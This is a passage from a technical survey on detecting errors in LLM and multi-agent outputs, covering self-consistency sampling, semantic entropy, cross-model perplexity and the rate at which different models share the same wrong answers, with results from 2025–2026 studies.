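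With ten samples per question, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 across 30 task-model combinations, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed over wordings instead of meanings. Long texts need an extra step, because two versions of a whole report would never match. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question.

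They designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. If the cold-weather researcher found no figure and invented one, ten runs would probably produce several different figures. If the researcher misreads the table the same way every time, the entropy is zero.

### Agreement and correctness on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often a model repeats the same wrong answer on two difficult benchmarks. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME is a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course, whom Ding calls runners, wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or its smaller versions, mini and nano.

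Each runner compared two set-ups on the same questions: nano with mini, mini with and without step-by-step reasoning, or mini with the full GPT-4.1. Together, the runners produced 5,300 sets of 50 samples, or 265,000 samples in all, on 394 questions. On average, 2.5 runners sampled each question in each set-up, so Ding could check whether errors recurred under different prompts.

Ding then measured the rank correlation between C and whether the majority answer was right. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across the twelve combinations of set-up and benchmark, where 0 would mean no relationship, so agreement carries some information about correctness, but not much. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) analyses Ding's data and samples from five open models, and reports AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement.

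The table shows what would happen on GPQA if an operator accepted only answers with a C of at least 0.8. The mini and GPT-4.1 rows cover the same questions.

| Set-up | Mean C | Coverage | Error rate, all answers | Error rate, answers let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano | 0.76 | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| mini | 0.82 | 62% | 48% | 36% |
| mini, step by step | 0.79 | 59% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 77% | 52% | 48% |

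GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model, with a C of 0.8 or more on 77% of entries, but 48% of those answers were wrong. Answering a random 77% of entries would give an error rate of 52%, so the threshold lowers the error rate by only about four percentage points. For mini with step-by-step reasoning, the reduction is 14 points.

Ding suggests that post-training may have concentrated GPT-4.1's probability on a single answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this. Because the runners had not recorded which version of each model they used, Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions. Both models got 48% right, and GPT-4.1 again reached a C of 0.8 more often (81% against 63%). Its correlation between agreement and correctness was again lower, but 48 questions are too few to establish that difference.

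Many of the errors also recurred across runners. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every runner who sampled the question, though that was often only two or three people. Some of these questions may be ambiguous or have an incorrect answer key, which would make the model look worse than it is.

Multiple choice also limits how well any such signal can do, because the signal can't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculates this limit for Gemma-3-12B, which answered 38.6% of GPQA questions correctly. If the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.386, so k is about 0.18. More than half of its right answers would then be lucky guesses, and no signal computed from its output could have an AUROC above 0.735.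 Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, which is mediocre, but less so against a maximum of 0.735 than against 1.

Agreement was more useful for saving money. Stopping once the samples reached a consensus would have cut the number of samples by 60% with no increase in errors. Sending questions with low agreement to a larger model worked less well. The best version of this approach got 36% right, compared with 40% for always using mini, because GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than mini on these questions.

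### Errors that recur in every sample

Some of the agreement on GPQA came from the order of the options. For each of 48 questions, Ding drew 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two shuffled orders. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 56% of the questions, and mini's on 35%. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, although the uncertainty ranges overlap because there were so few questions. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever its content, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread.

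If multiple-choice options stay in the same order, a model's bias toward a certain position in the list pushes every sample the same way and looks like confidence. Shuffling the options between samples would make the same bias show up as disagreement. Shuffling is easy with multiple choice, but agents mostly produce free text, where it is harder to know which detail of the prompt to vary.

Shuffling does not help if the model has learned something false. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on science and trivia questions, and separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because a repeated error has zero entropy by definition, while the samples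 for a right answer sometimes differ.

Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama families. As the models grew, errors that varied from one sample to the next became much rarer, while repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Larger models therefore make fewer errors, but repeated sampling can detect a smaller share of them.

### Agreement compared with the model's own judgement

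An operator could instead ask the model to judge its own answer. Ding compared C with two such signals on 50 GPQA questions answered by mini. The first was the model's stated confidence, averaged over ten requests. The second was P(True), the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when shown its own majority answer.

| Signal | Rank correlation with correctness | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
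| Self-consistency | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence (39 questions) | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Average of the three rankings | 0.30 | 0.13 |

With so few questions, the differences in correlation could easily be due to chance. Stated confidence may also have had an easier set of questions, because it was readable for only 39 of them. Combining the signals more than halved the calibration error but did not raise the correlation. For an alarm, this is only a modest gain, since rescaling a single signal can also correct its calibration.

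Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals on one mathematics benchmark and found that it did no better than agreement alone on four others. P(True) may still be worth using alongside agreement. On the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues collected, its AUROC was 0.53 to 0.75, which is weak but better than that of semantic entropy in seven of eight comparisons.

### Newer models

OpenAI has since replaced the GPT-4.1 family, so Ding's error rates do not describe current models. Ding also ran a smaller check on three more recent Claude models, which Anthropic has since superseded too, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a C of 0.8 on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate overall, and only 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.74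 for Sonnet and 0.44 for Opus. Ding could not control the sampling temperature, which sets how random the answers are, so the comparison with GPT-4.1 is loose. But the results suggest that agreement, like stated confidence, is a more reliable sign of correctness in some models than in others, even within one company's range.

Althoubi studied models trained to reason at length before they answer, which Ding did not. The study used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without such reasoning, and drew eight samples on each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was switched on. On GPQA, for example, the chance of a match rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model.

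Reasoning also made errors rarer. The average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. On the four benchmarks not used for fitting, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger. Agreement was still a useful signal for these models, though slightly weaker.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the consistency of the newest models on 544 questions that are easy for people. They asked each question six times and estimated how often a model would be right at least once in four tries and how often it would be right all four times. The difference is the share of questions on which four tries would give both right and wrong answers.

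Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, answers 83.6% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries and 52.6% correctly all four times, so repeated sampling would reveal instability on 31% of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest, the figures are 97.9% and 97.5%. Only 0.4% of questions would give mixed results, while 2.1% would be wrong on all four tries, so most of Astra's few errors occur on questions it gets wrong every time. Repeated sampling can still detect some of these failures if the wrong answers differ, for instance if the model counts five mugs in a picture on one try and seven on the next.

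Changing the question slightly revealed more. The questions came in 136 families of four, with details such as names or layout varied within each family. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but right on all 16 tries in a family (four per question) only 86% of the time on average. Among the 12 best models, in most families with any failure, the model failed on exactly one question and answered the other three correctly on all six tries.

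An operator may therefore learn more by rewording a question between samples than by repeating it verbatim. Kelly and colleagues did not test this as a monitor, and some of their variants have different right answers, so a program could not simply compare the replies. They also chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, which probably makes failures more common than in ordinary use.

### Agents that are copies of one model

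Multi-agent systems often run the same model under several names. If three copies answer the same question from the same material without seeing each other's answers, their agreement is the self-consistency of one model with K = 3 samples.

In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 13 open models on mathematics, science and general knowledge, using teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. They predicted each team's accuracy by drawing at random from the model's individual answers, with an average error of half a percentage point. As a team grows, its majority vote settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, adding copies makes the team more likely to choose it. Going from 2 copies to 30 raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

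They express the value of N copies as an equivalent number of independent agents,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the copies' successes. If ρ is 0.8, five copies are worth 5/4.2 = 1.19 independent agents and thirty are worth 30/24.2 = 1.24. Across the 13 models, five copies were worth between 1.06 and 1.40.

Most of these models had to answer before giving their reasoning. Two that reasoned first gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from a vote among 30 copies, so copies can help more when their reasoning differs. However, *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that if agents' outputs depend on the truth only through a shared internal representation of the question, no statistic of those outputs can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one.

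Agreement is even weaker evidence when the samples start from the same unfinished work than when they are generated afresh. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about repeated readings of a single line of reasoning, which are all wrong if the part they share is wrong. In the bus example, an operator might run the writer ten times on the researcher's note, "range falls 32% in winter". The drafts would probably agree, and all of them would lack the condition about −5 °C. The operator would have to rerun the researcher as well to have a chance of catching the omission.

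An additional copy adds much more information if it reads a different source. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had copies of a small model estimate a fictional company's revenue from short memos, and combined their reports into a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. With one report, the range contained it 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, treated as independent, the range became far too narrow and contained the true value only 26% of the time. With 16 reports on 16 separate memos, it contained the true value 93% of the time.

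It was hard to infer from the text of the reports how many memos they were based on. Bara tried a program that grouped reports with similar explanations and counted each group as one source. Changing the style of the explanations shifted its count by 1.4 on average, while increasing the number of memos from one to four shifted it by only 0.04. An operator who wants to treat agreement between copies as corroboration therefore needs a record of which documents each copy read.

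## A second model reads the answer

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A model from another company, with different training data, may make different ones, so an operator can use it to check the first model's answers. The method that takes the least compute is to have the second model read the finished answer, without writing anything, and measure the probability it assigns to the answer's words. Gorbett and Jana tested this method on small open models in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*.

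### From token probabilities to a score

Suppose the cold-weather researcher reports that the buses lose 32% of their range below −5 °C. The check has four steps:

1. A program joins the question and the answer into one text and gives it to the second model, the reader.
2. The reader processes the whole text in one pass. At each position in the answer, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the question and the answer so far.
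3. The program looks up the probability of the token that the answer actually contains at each position.
4. It combines these probabilities into one score and raises an alarm if the score is high.

The second model needs only one pass because the text already exists, whereas a model writing an answer normally needs a new pass for every token. Zhao and colleagues used the same operation, which they called teacher forcing, to score tool calls.

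The first score is cross-model perplexity:

CMP = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ).

Here x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t of the answer, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the probability that the reader assigns to yₜ given the question and the earlier tokens. The score is lowest, at 1, when every token has a probability of 1.

For example, the four tokens of an answer might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.02 and 0.9. Their logarithms are −0.11, −0.22, −3.91 and −0.11, which average −1.09, so the perplexity is e^1.09, or about 3.0. If the third token had a probability of 0.7 instead, the perplexity would be about 1.2.

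The second score, cross-model entropy, comes from the same pass:

CME = −(1/T) Σₜ Σ_w p(w | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ln p(w | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where w runs over every token in the reader's vocabulary. It measures how widely the reader spreads its probability at each position, whichever token the answer has there.

Cross-model perplexity and cross-model entropy can differ a lot. Suppose again that the third token has a probability of 0.02. If the reader gives 0.95 to one alternative and 0.03 to another, the entropy at that position is only 0.23. If the reader instead spreads its probability evenly over 50 tokens, the entropy is 3.91. The perplexity is the same in both cases because the third token's probability is still 0.02. Cross-model entropy can therefore miss an error when the reader strongly favours a different answer, but it is less likely to flag a correct answer for unusual wording.

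### Results on four tests

Gorbett and Jana paired seven models from five families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair answered up to 2,000 questions per test, and the other read the answers. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K has arithmetic word problems that the model solves step by step. TriviaQA has short factual questions, which the models answered once with a relevant passage and once without. The table gives the mean AUROC over 14 or 15 pairs.

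| Test | Longest answer allowed | Own entropy | Own perplexity | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5 tokens | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| TriviaQA, with passage | 8 tokens | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 8 tokens | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K | 256 tokens | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

On average, both cross-model scores beat the first model's own uncertainty on MMLU and GSM8K, though the gain on GSM8K was small. On TriviaQA without the passage, the first model's own entropy did best, and it takes almost no computation. With the passage, cross-model entropy beat the first model's entropy by only 0.01. The paper's abstract therefore goes too far in presenting both cross-model scores as better across these benchmarks.

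The averages also include many very weak models. When both models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, cross-model perplexity beat the first model's entropy in four of six cases on MMLU and five of six on GSM8K, but in only one of twelve on TriviaQA.

The method helps most with confident errors that the reader would not make. When OLMo-7B answered MMLU questions, its own entropy had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, while cross-model perplexity with Qwen-7B as the reader reached 0.90. If the reader is prone to the same error, it may give the wrong answer a high probability. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines this false agreement.

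Gorbett and Jana attribute their worst result to shared gaps in knowledge. It came from answers that Mistral-7B gave to TriviaQA questions with the passage supplied. With Qwen-7B as the reader, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. Shared gaps probably aren't the whole explanation, because Mistral's own perplexity did even worse on the same answers, at 0.30. Something about the answers' form, such as wording or length, may have distorted both perplexity scores.

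An operator can also use the score to decide which questions to send to a stronger model. Gorbett and Jana measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this recovers, averaged over every possible share of questions sent. Random routing scores 0.5 by their formula, not 0 as they state, because sending any share of the questions at random recovers the same share of the gap on average. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity scored 0.80 and the first model's entropy scored 0.55, hardly better than random routing. On GSM8K, the scores were closer, at 0.63 and 0.58.

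### Whether the reader has to be the stronger model

On MMLU, Gorbett and Jana found almost no correlation (0.12) between the AUROC of cross-model perplexity and how much more accurate the reader was than the model that wrote the answer. They conclude that a reader of the same size from another family is good enough for such questions. On TriviaQA with the passage, a larger gap in accuracy went with a higher AUROC (a correlation of 0.63), and on GSM8K there was no clear trend.

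The conclusion about MMLU is too generous. The correlation of 0.12 leaves out two pairs in which the models were about equally accurate. Including them raises it to 0.32, which is still weak evidence with 15 pairs. Across MMLU and TriviaQA, five pairs had accuracies within three percentage points of each other. In those pairs, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.62, and the first model's own entropy had a higher AUROC in all five. Qwen-7B and OLMo-7B were the same size, but Qwen answered 72% of the MMLU questions correctly and OLMo answered 56%.

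The results therefore suggest that the reader should be somewhat better at the task than the first model, but does not have to be much better or larger. Gorbett and Jana tested no reader that was less accurate than the first model. This matters to an operator whose agents already run on the strongest model available, because any other model used as the reader would be weaker. The largest models in the study had about 8 billion parameters, so it is also unclear how well the method would work on a frontier model's errors.

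### One wrong word in a long answer

Perplexity averages over the answer, so a single error counts for less as the answer gets longer. In the four-token example, one token with a probability of 0.02 raised the perplexity from about 1.2 to 3.0. In a 100-token answer with one token at 0.02 and the rest at 0.9, the perplexity is 1.15, compared with 1.11 if every token is at 0.9. A correct answer in slightly less familiar wording, with every token at 0.85, would score 1.18, so it would look more suspicious than the answer with the error. If the bus report says 23% instead of 32%, the report's perplexity will hardly change.

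Many improbable tokens are harmless, so using only the least probable token instead can mislead. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) lists "Okay", "Alright" and "Just" among the most frequent improbable tokens in models' reasoning. They occur at points where several words would have done equally well, and longer texts contain more such points.

*Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that averages the token probabilities within each word, averages each word's result with its neighbour's, and keeps the lowest pair average. In the 100-token example, if every token is a word, this score falls from 0.90 to 0.46 when the improbable token appears, however long the answer is.

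One of their examples is an answer that claimed that "France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War", although its sources stated that India had opposed American involvement. This answer ranked at the 39.5th percentile of risk by perplexity and at the 99.9th by the lowest pair. But another answer, which gave unsupported instructions for baking eggs, ranked at the first percentile by both scores because the model had written all of it with high confidence.

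In these two examples, the scores came from a model of the same family as the one that wrote the answer. Qiao and colleagues also had three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters read 847 existing open-ended answers, which is closer to using a second reader. The average AUROC was weak for every score, at 0.49 for the least probable token, 0.57 for perplexity, 0.60 for the lowest pair and 0.63 for entropy. The best length of text to average over differed between datasets, so an operator would have to choose it using labelled outputs.

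In long texts, an answer's wording can also distort a second model's scores. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) had already applied one model's token probabilities to another model's answers, although Gorbett and Jana write that they know of no work before theirs that did so. It used LLaMA-30B to score 1,908 sentences from encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, of which 73% contained errors. On a measure where random ranking scores 0.73, the average log-probability under LLaMA scored 0.75 and LLaMA's entropy 0.81, compared with 0.83 for GPT-3's own probabilities. Other models used in LLaMA's place did little better than chance. *SelfCheckGPT* explains that models have different styles, so a second model may give ordinary words a low probability.

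As a remedy, Gorbett and Jana tried scoring only the final number in GSM8K answers, without the reasoning. The AUROC rose in two of eight pairs and fell in the other six, and the average dropped from 0.66 to 0.62. The reasoning evidently contains useful evidence too, even if averaging dilutes it.

### Asking for a second answer or a verdict

The second model can also answer the question itself, so that a program can compare the two answers, or it can judge whether the first answer is correct. Gorbett and Jana compared these options on pairs where the second model was more than five percentage points more accurate than the first. To get the second model's judgment, they asked it whether the answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The table also includes semantic entropy, which uses only samples from the first model.

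| Method | Extra work | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | One reading | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | One reading | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Yes-or-no verdict | One reading | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Comparison with a second answer | One more answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten more answers | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

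On MMLU, the answer is a single letter, so writing a second answer takes about as much compute as reading the first, and the two methods perform about equally well. Reading saves the most compute on GSM8K, where it takes one pass and a second answer can take up to 256, but it also performs much worse there than writing a second answer. The case for a reader is therefore strongest when the operator has many long outputs to screen and can run a more compute-intensive check on only a few. The operator usually also has to host the reader, as with Zhao and colleagues' surrogate.

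The 0.90 on GSM8K is partly due to how accurate the second models were. Llama-1B solved 37% of the problems and Qwen-7B solved 90%. Comparing their answers gave an AUROC of 0.985, but an operator with both models would do better to use Qwen's answers. The 0.92 for OLMo-7B and Qwen-7B is more useful because their accuracies were closer, at 84% and 90%.

The yes-or-no verdicts were close to guessing on three of the four tests. Even the 0.60 on GSM8K is doubtful, because the paper's two sets of results for the same eight pairs average 0.63 and 0.46. Larger models can give better verdicts, as the surrogate did on Zhao and colleagues' coding tasks.

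The wording of the question also matters. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judge models rated explanations of why a request had failed. They rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether the reasons were correct, but these ratings separated useful explanations from useless ones with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62. One judge reached an AUROC of 0.97 when asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved. For the bus report, "Does the source give 32% for all winter days or only for days below −5 °C?" is probably a better question than "Is this report correct?"

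A judge can also solve the problem first and then compare results, as in one of the prompts in *Do Before You Judge* (2025). The verdict is then partly a comparison of two answers, and it takes about as much compute as such a comparison.

### Disagreement in text, numbers and code

Comparing separate answers requires a rule for what counts as different. Gorbett and Jana compared the answers as strings, which works when the answer is a letter or a final number but raises false alarms when two models word the same answer differently.

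To compare numbers, a program should convert units and allow a tolerance that suits the task. A tolerance of two percentage points would accept "about a third" as a match for 32% and still flag 23%. For code, comparing the text helps little, because two correct programs can look very different. The operator can run both on the same inputs and compare what they return, although both may still fail on an input that nobody tried. Token probabilities also apply to code, and *Functional Entropy* (2026) includes the average and the lowest token probability among its predictors of whether a program works.

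When answers are short free text, a program can group them by meaning across models. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) extends semantic entropy in this way. If one model answers 32% five times and another answers 23% five times, each model's entropy is zero, but the entropy of the pooled answers is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid grouping altogether. They give each pair of answers a similarity score, which is 1 when the meanings match, and compute

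- own variation = 1 − average similarity among the first model's answers;
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the first model's answers and those of the other models;
- cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − own variation.

Suppose the first model always gives the same answer, and its average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.6. Its own variation is 0, and total uncertainty and cross-model disagreement are both 0.4. If its own answers also had an average similarity of 0.6 to one another, total uncertainty would still be 0.4, but all of it would come from the model's own variation.

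They tested this on ten tasks with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, taking two answers from each model. On every task, total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than an estimate from ten samples of one model, so the improvement did not require more samples. The gain was 0.15 on questions that combine several facts, but small on arithmetic and on questions about scientific papers. Cross-model disagreement was most informative where the first model's answers hardly varied, which is where self-consistency fails. Adding a single second model less than half the size of the first also helped on trivia questions.

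The gains were smaller with larger models. On short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models. Hamidieh and colleagues also found that cross-model disagreement worked poorly on summaries, because two good summaries can include different facts. The same would apply to much of what a writer agent produces.

Whole reports need to be compared passage by passage. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) prompts a judge to say whether each passage agrees with a reference text, with "yes", "no" or "neutral" as the possible answers. The neutral option matters because a second report may not mention the fact in question. If the program counted every omission as a contradiction, almost any two reports would disagree.

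Even with a fixed list of possible answers, disagreement can be too common to serve as an alarm. In a company study, Lenz Research had a panel of models give verdicts on 997 claims. On 63% of the claims, at least one model dissented from the majority or there was no majority. On 23%, at least two models were two or more verdict options apart. An operator who held every claim with any disagreement would have to investigate most of the claims, so the threshold would have to depend on how many models dissent and by how much.

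### Agents with different assignments

The price researcher and the cold-weather researcher work on different questions, so their notes can be compared only where they overlap. If one note gives a bus's battery size as 350 kWh and the other gives 450 kWh for the same bus, a program that extracts quantities from both notes can flag the conflict. Where they don't overlap, the operator has to give the same question to two agents that run on different models. This roughly doubles the work, so it makes most sense for the few figures on which the report's conclusion depends. The comparison should take place before the agents see each other's answers, because agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence.

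The reader needs the same documents as the agent that wrote the answer, but no second agent has to repeat the assignment. Without the transit agency's page, the reader may give "32" a low probability simply because many other percentages are plausible. With the page in its context, it can match the number to its source, but it must process the page as well as the answer.

Omissions are harder to detect with perplexity, which scores only the words in the text. The note "range falls 32% in winter" omits the condition "below −5 °C" but otherwise follows the source closely, so a second model given the source page could easily assign every word a high probability.

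## Errors that several models share

Any monitor based on disagreement, including cross-model perplexity, can miss false agreement, in which two models accept the same false claim. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana measured how often this happens. They had 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, separately judge whether the same claims were true. The claims came from five datasets and included short factual statements such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions, and claims about the content of a passage or the sentiment of a film review.

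### Error rates and error correlation

Take only the false claims, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of them that the two models accept. False agreement, the share that both accept, is

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ is the error correlation, which is 0 for independent errors. The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from the correlation.

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and a better one accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. That is a tenth of the better model's errors, so disagreement exposes the other 90%. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.3 and each model's accuracy is unchanged, the share that both accept rises to 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218 = 0.025, or about 2.5%, and disagreement exposes only about half of the better model's errors.

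| Error correlation | False agreement | Better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% |

The last row is the worst case, because two models cannot err together more often than the better one errs.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana read each model's judgment from its probability of answering "Yes" without reasoning first, and from a probe on its activations. The probe was similar to the one Mammen and colleagues fitted to coding agents, but was trained to tell true claims from false ones. With thresholds set so that both methods accepted the same number of claims, false agreement averaged 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for one type of probe. The probes did better because they were more accurate, which reduced the overlap expected from chance from 9.3% to 5.4%. The part due to correlation fell only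 from 4.0% to 3.7%. Even with probes, disagreement exposed only about two fifths of the better reader's errors.

### Looking for shared errors without labels

Computing false agreement takes labelled claims, which an operator doesn't have at run time. Some of it can be found without labels by showing the models each claim and its opposite, separately. For the bus report, a pair might be:

- The buses lose at least 30% of their range on every winter day.
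- On some winter days, the buses lose less than 30% of their range.

When exactly one of two claims is true, a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, even if the operator can't tell which. If two models both accept both claims, they make the same error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana call the fraction of pairs of claims on which this happens the consistency floor, because the rate of false agreement cannot be lower.

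Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, both reject the true claim. They accept "every winter day" and reject "some winter days", so their verdicts are consistent but wrong. No check on the verdicts alone can find these errors, because the models would have given the same verdicts if the other claim had been true.

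In the models' own answers, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, largely because the models tended to answer "Yes" to everything. After a correction for this bias, the range was 30% to 78%, and for probes it was 5% to 77%. A low floor does not show that models share few errors, because two models that never contradict themselves have a floor of zero however many errors they share. In a real deployment, a program would also have to write the opposite claims, and accepting both claims in a pair would not be an error if both were true.

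On the three datasets about passages and reviews, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The floor, which is computed without labels, was 2% to 11%. On simple facts, less than 3% of jointly accepted claims were false. Half the claims in this test were false by design, so an operator whose agents make fewer errors should expect lower figures.

The floor gives a rate but doesn't show which of the other accepted claims are wrong. To rank them, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana trained a classifier on the activations of both models. Its average AUROC was 0.82 on new claims from the dataset it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on unseen datasets, depending on the type of probe. It reached 0.83 on film reviews without training on any, but was close to guessing on the misconception questions. With simple facts held out, its AUROC fell as low as 0.11 for one pair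 of models, meaning it ranked most of the shared errors as safer than the true claims, and an operator without labels could not have noticed this.

A simpler score carried over better because it needed no training beyond that of the probes. It ranks the accepted claims by how close the less certain of the two probes came to rejecting them. Its AUROC was 0.77 with one type of probe and 0.71 with the other. The trained classifier worked just as well with one model's activations as with both models'. Shared errors are therefore detectable mainly because each model individually shows some uncertainty about them. A confidence signal can catch some of the errors that disagreement misses, but this form of it needs labelled claims to fit the probes and models with public weights.

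### Models from different families

A common precaution is to choose the second model from a different company. In the same study, this reduced error correlation from an average of 0.36 within model families to 0.26 across families with one type of probe, and from 0.42 to 0.35 with the other. But false agreement hardly changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type of probe and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second.

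The comparison was slightly unfair to mixed pairs, because two of the five families had only one model each, and these weaker-than-average models could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, mixed and same-family pairs had the same rate in the second comparison, 8.4%. The first still favoured mixed pairs by about a percentage point, but this difference was no longer statistically clear when the models in each pair also had to be of similar size. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing that two models come from different families helps little in predicting how many errors they share.

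Choosing the least correlated pair of models can also lead to more false agreement. On simple facts, that pair had a false agreement rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because its models were less accurate.

Under the formula, correlation appears to matter more when models are accurate. The models in this study accepted roughly 20% of false claims. At that rate, chance alone produces an overlap of 4%, and a correlation of 0.3 adds 4.8 percentage points. For the models with error rates of 10% and 5%, chance produces only 0.5%, and the same correlation adds 2 points. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for these models would reduce false agreement by almost a quarter, from 2.9% to 2.2%. This assumes that accurate models can be as uncorrelated as weak ones, and there is evidence that they are not.

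Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on Stanford's Helm and 349 on one run by Hugging Face. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Helm, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, it was 42%, compared with 13%. A regression then estimated how the rate varies with the characteristics of the two models:

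| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | – |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Models from the same developer make similar errors, but on Helm, accuracy had much more effect on this overlap than the developer did. Two accurate models from different developers may therefore share more errors than two weak models from the same one.

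It isn't clear how much of this reflects models becoming more alike. Accurate models fail mainly on hard questions, where one wrong option may be especially plausible, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two models that both gave the correct answer would count as sharing an error. The models on these leaderboards are also old, but in a small check on more recent ones, Ding found that some GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

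Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Kim and colleagues also simulated grading models with another model's answers as the answer key. The grader overrated nearly all models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. An operator who estimates an agent's error rate this way will tend to underestimate it.

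### Nine judges, two votes

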